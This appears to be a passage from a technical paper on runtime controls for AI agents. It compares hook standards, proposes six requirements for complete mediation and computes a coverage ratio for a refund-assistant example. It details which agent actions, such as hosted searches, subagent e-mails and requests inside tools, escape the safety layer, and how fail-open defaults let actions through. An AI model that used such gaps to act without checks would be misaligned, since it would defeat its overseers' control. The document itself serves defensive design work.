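| Agent Control Standard | 0.1.0, May 2026; part of OWASP's project since September | Events and a Guardian's responses | Yes, if the framework reports the action and obeys |
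| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Public preview | Policy points and verdicts | Yes, if the host program enforces the verdict |
| Abak's draft | Individual draft, September 2026 | Evidence that a control arrived and took effect | No |

### Mediation and enforcement

These specifications differ mainly in how much of the process they cover, from deciding on an action to enforcing that decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates deciding from enforcing. A "reasoning plane" mediates, meaning it examines the agent's step and decides what should happen. It can do so at seven points, from the formation of a plan to the writing of the audit record. Four other planes enforce the decision through the company's network, identity system, computers and data stores.

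For example, if the reasoning plane decides that the shop's order details must not go to the fraud service, the network plane would block the service's address. In Tallam's design, an action proceeds only if every plane that applies to it confirms it has done its part.

A hook standard mostly concerns mediation. It can specify when a framework must request a decision and which responses it must accept. Enforcement also requires that the action cannot be carried out another way, which a framework cannot guarantee for code it does not control. Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that the design achieves full mediation. The reference implementation tests the policy engine, and testing with live agents is left to future work.

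### Six requirements

The gaps in current frameworks suggest six requirements for a standard that aims at complete mediation.

First, the standard needs a closed list of effect types, including reading protected data, sending data to another party, changing stored data, starting another agent or program, and moving money. Because the list is closed, the framework would block any effect it cannot assign to a type, as in Maloyan and Namiot's design for tracking where text came from. Current specifications mostly list steps in the agent's loop, such as a tool call or a memory write, but different steps can have the same effect. For example, Codex can change a file with a patch or a shell command.

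Each type then needs a blocking event. The event has to include enough information to make a decision, such as the recipient and the amount, and the effect must not happen until that decision is made. For hosted tools, only the model provider can do this. OpenAI's approvals for hosted MCP show that a provider can pause in the middle of a request, so a similar pause before a web search seems feasible.

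Subagents, background agents and agents that take over after a handoff should all inherit these checks. A subagent's own definition could add checks but not remove any. Each event should identify the agent that proposed the action and the agent that started it, because a rule may depend on both.

The standard also has to state what happens when a check fails. In Strands Agents, a crash in an intervention handler stops the whole request by default, but developers can set each handler to deny only the pending operation or to log the error and proceed. According to bar-capsule, ACS by default lets the action proceed and records an audit event when no decision arrives. That suits a logging hook, but a standard for safety checks should require refusal by default. It should cover crashes, timeouts and unrecognised answers separately, since frameworks treat them differently.

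Framework makers should publish a machine-readable list of the tools and events their hooks don't cover with each release. OpenAI's documentation lists tools that skip its guardrails, but a developer has to find the right page, and the English and Japanese versions have differed. With a machine-readable list, a company's deployment system could refuse to start an agent that uses an excluded tool. Makers would also have no reason to invent values, as the early Cursor adapter did, for events their product cannot report.

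Finally, makers should repeat conformance tests for every release. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) supplies 73 signed test vectors with a draft specification. A test vector is a prepared input with its expected result, so different teams can check their software against the same cases. Vectors work well for testing whether a policy engine returns the right decision. To test whether the framework calls the engine at all, the tester has to run the agent, deny an action and confirm that the file, payment or message does not exist. A skipped test should count as a failure.

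### Counting the refund assistant's checks

An assessor can express the result as a coverage ratio:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{effects preceded by a check able to refuse them}}{\text{all effects}}$$

In this ratio, "effect" also includes reading customer data, sending text to another company and starting an agent, because a company may want to refuse those too. A check that runs in parallel with the action does not count, and neither does a hook that only records events.

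Suppose the shop's main agent starts its subagent with an ordinary function tool call, as in Deep Agents. The shop's safety layer can refuse the order lookup (action 1), the start of the subagent (action 4) and the refund (action 6). The shop can learn about the hosted web search (action 2) afterwards from the model's response. The safety layer receives nothing about the memory note (action 3), the subagent's e-mail (action 5) or the fraud check (action 7). Coverage, counted as the actions the safety layer can refuse, is 3 of 7, or 43%.

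The table adds the six requirements one at a time. It assumes that the model provider supports a blocking event for searches and that the background job writes its note through a memory component with a hook.

| Requirement added | What changes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | The safety layer can refuse actions 1, 4 and 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Closed list of effects | All seven actions have to be counted | 3 of 7 |
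| Blocking event for each type | The web search and the memory note get a check | 5 of 7 |
| Inheritance by subagents | The e-mail gets a check | 6 of 7 |
| Refusal when a check fails | A crash no longer lets a refund through | 6 of 7 |
| Declared exclusions | The shop learns that requests inside tools have no check | 6 of 7 |
| Tests for each release | The shop finds out if an update removes a check | 6 of 7 |

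Only two of the requirements raise the coverage figure, but the others make it trustworthy. For example, without a rule for failed checks, a crash in the refund hook would reduce coverage to 5 of 7 and leave the most expensive action unprotected until someone repaired the hook.

The fraud check remains because the framework does not control requests inside the refund tool. The shop can reach 7 of 7 by making the refund code request a decision before it sends the order, or by using a gate outside the framework.

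A single coverage ratio can also mislead. If an agent makes 999 checked order lookups and one unchecked refund, its coverage is 99.9%, although the only action that moved money had no check. A standard should therefore require a separate ratio for each type of effect. Even a perfect ratio would not show that the checks make good decisions. Showing that requires tests like those Yuan and colleagues ran on Aegis.

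### An independent count of effects

The denominator for coverage should come from a source other than the framework or the safety layer. If the safety layer counts only the actions it receives, the shop's coverage appears to be 3 of 3, or 100%. Adding the web search from the model's response to the total gives 3 of 4, or 75%. Both figures are too high because each total leaves out actions that the safety layer missed.

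The systems where the effects take place can provide a better count. For the refund assistant, the shop could use these records:

| Action | Independent record |
|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | The database's access log |
| 2. Hosted web search | The provider's usage record |
| 3. Memory note | The database's change log |
| 4. Start of a subagent | Model calls in the provider's usage record, matched to the test |
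| 5. E-mail | The mail service's log |
| 6. Refund | The payment company's statement |
| 7. Fraud check | A network log on the shop's server |

The shop could run ten test refunds and compare these records with the decisions its safety layer logged. If the mail service sent ten e-mails and the safety layer logged no decision for any of them, coverage for e-mail is zero. The shop doesn't need to know how its framework starts subagents to run this test.

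Monitoring in the operating system can supply part of the count for many agents at once. The slowdown that Zheng and colleagues measured for AgentSight would be acceptable in a test and probably in daily use. But such a monitor can't count hosted searches or the refunds inside an encrypted connection, so the shop would still need the other records.

### Objections to a strict standard

Tallam reports that the reference policy engine makes a decision in a few millionths of a second, not counting the time to send the request to another program or wait for a person. The work for framework makers is a bigger obstacle than decision time. They would have to add events to every handler, maintain tests and persuade model providers to pause hosted tools. If the standard demanded all of this at once, many would ignore it.

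The ACS project has chosen a small core for this reason, and in June its contributors were discussing whether to make some mandatory parts optional. A better compromise would be to let makers leave out hooks but require every maker to declare what it leaves out. Listing the missing checks takes much less work than building them, and customers can use the list to see where they need other protection.

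Agent frameworks also change quickly, which could make a detailed standard obsolete. Greptime (2026), a database company, found changes to OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a monitor that searched only for the old name would find nothing in the new records. OpenTelemetry reduces this risk by telling makers of existing instrumentation not to switch versions by default, but two programs may then describe the same event differently for a long time.

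A list of effects should need fewer revisions than a list of framework features, because a new kind of tool will often produce a familiar effect, such as a payment or an e-mail. Zheng and colleagues argue similarly for monitoring at the kernel and the network, whose interfaces change far more slowly than agent frameworks. Makers would still have to match each new tool to the right type of effect, and a closed list would block the tool until they did.

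Privacy is a more serious objection because a useful check often needs personal data. The shop has to inspect the recipient and text of each e-mail to enforce its rule about order details. If it stores everything it inspects, its audit log becomes another database of customers' addresses. OpenTelemetry leaves messages and system instructions out of its records unless a developer opts in. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says that prompts and responses routinely contain personal data. The problem also arose with the ACS adapters, when bar-capsule did not publish the messages captured from Cursor because they contained details that could identify a session.

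A standard can let a check use data that the record leaves out. The check could compare an e-mail's recipient with the customer's address and record only that they matched. The optional audit profile of the Agent Control Standard stores a hash of each request, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from its contents. An investigator who has the original request can confirm that it is the one the Guardian received, but cannot read the request from the hash alone. However, a Guardian hosted by a security company would still receive the order details, so the shop would have to run the Guardian on its own computers or remove the customer's details first.

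A framework standard cannot cover code that the framework does not observe. David and colleagues' result about arbitrary programs also rules out a general test for certifying every tool in advance. The standard can require the maker to declare that requests made inside a tool are excluded, but the check on those requests has to be in the tool's own code or outside the framework.
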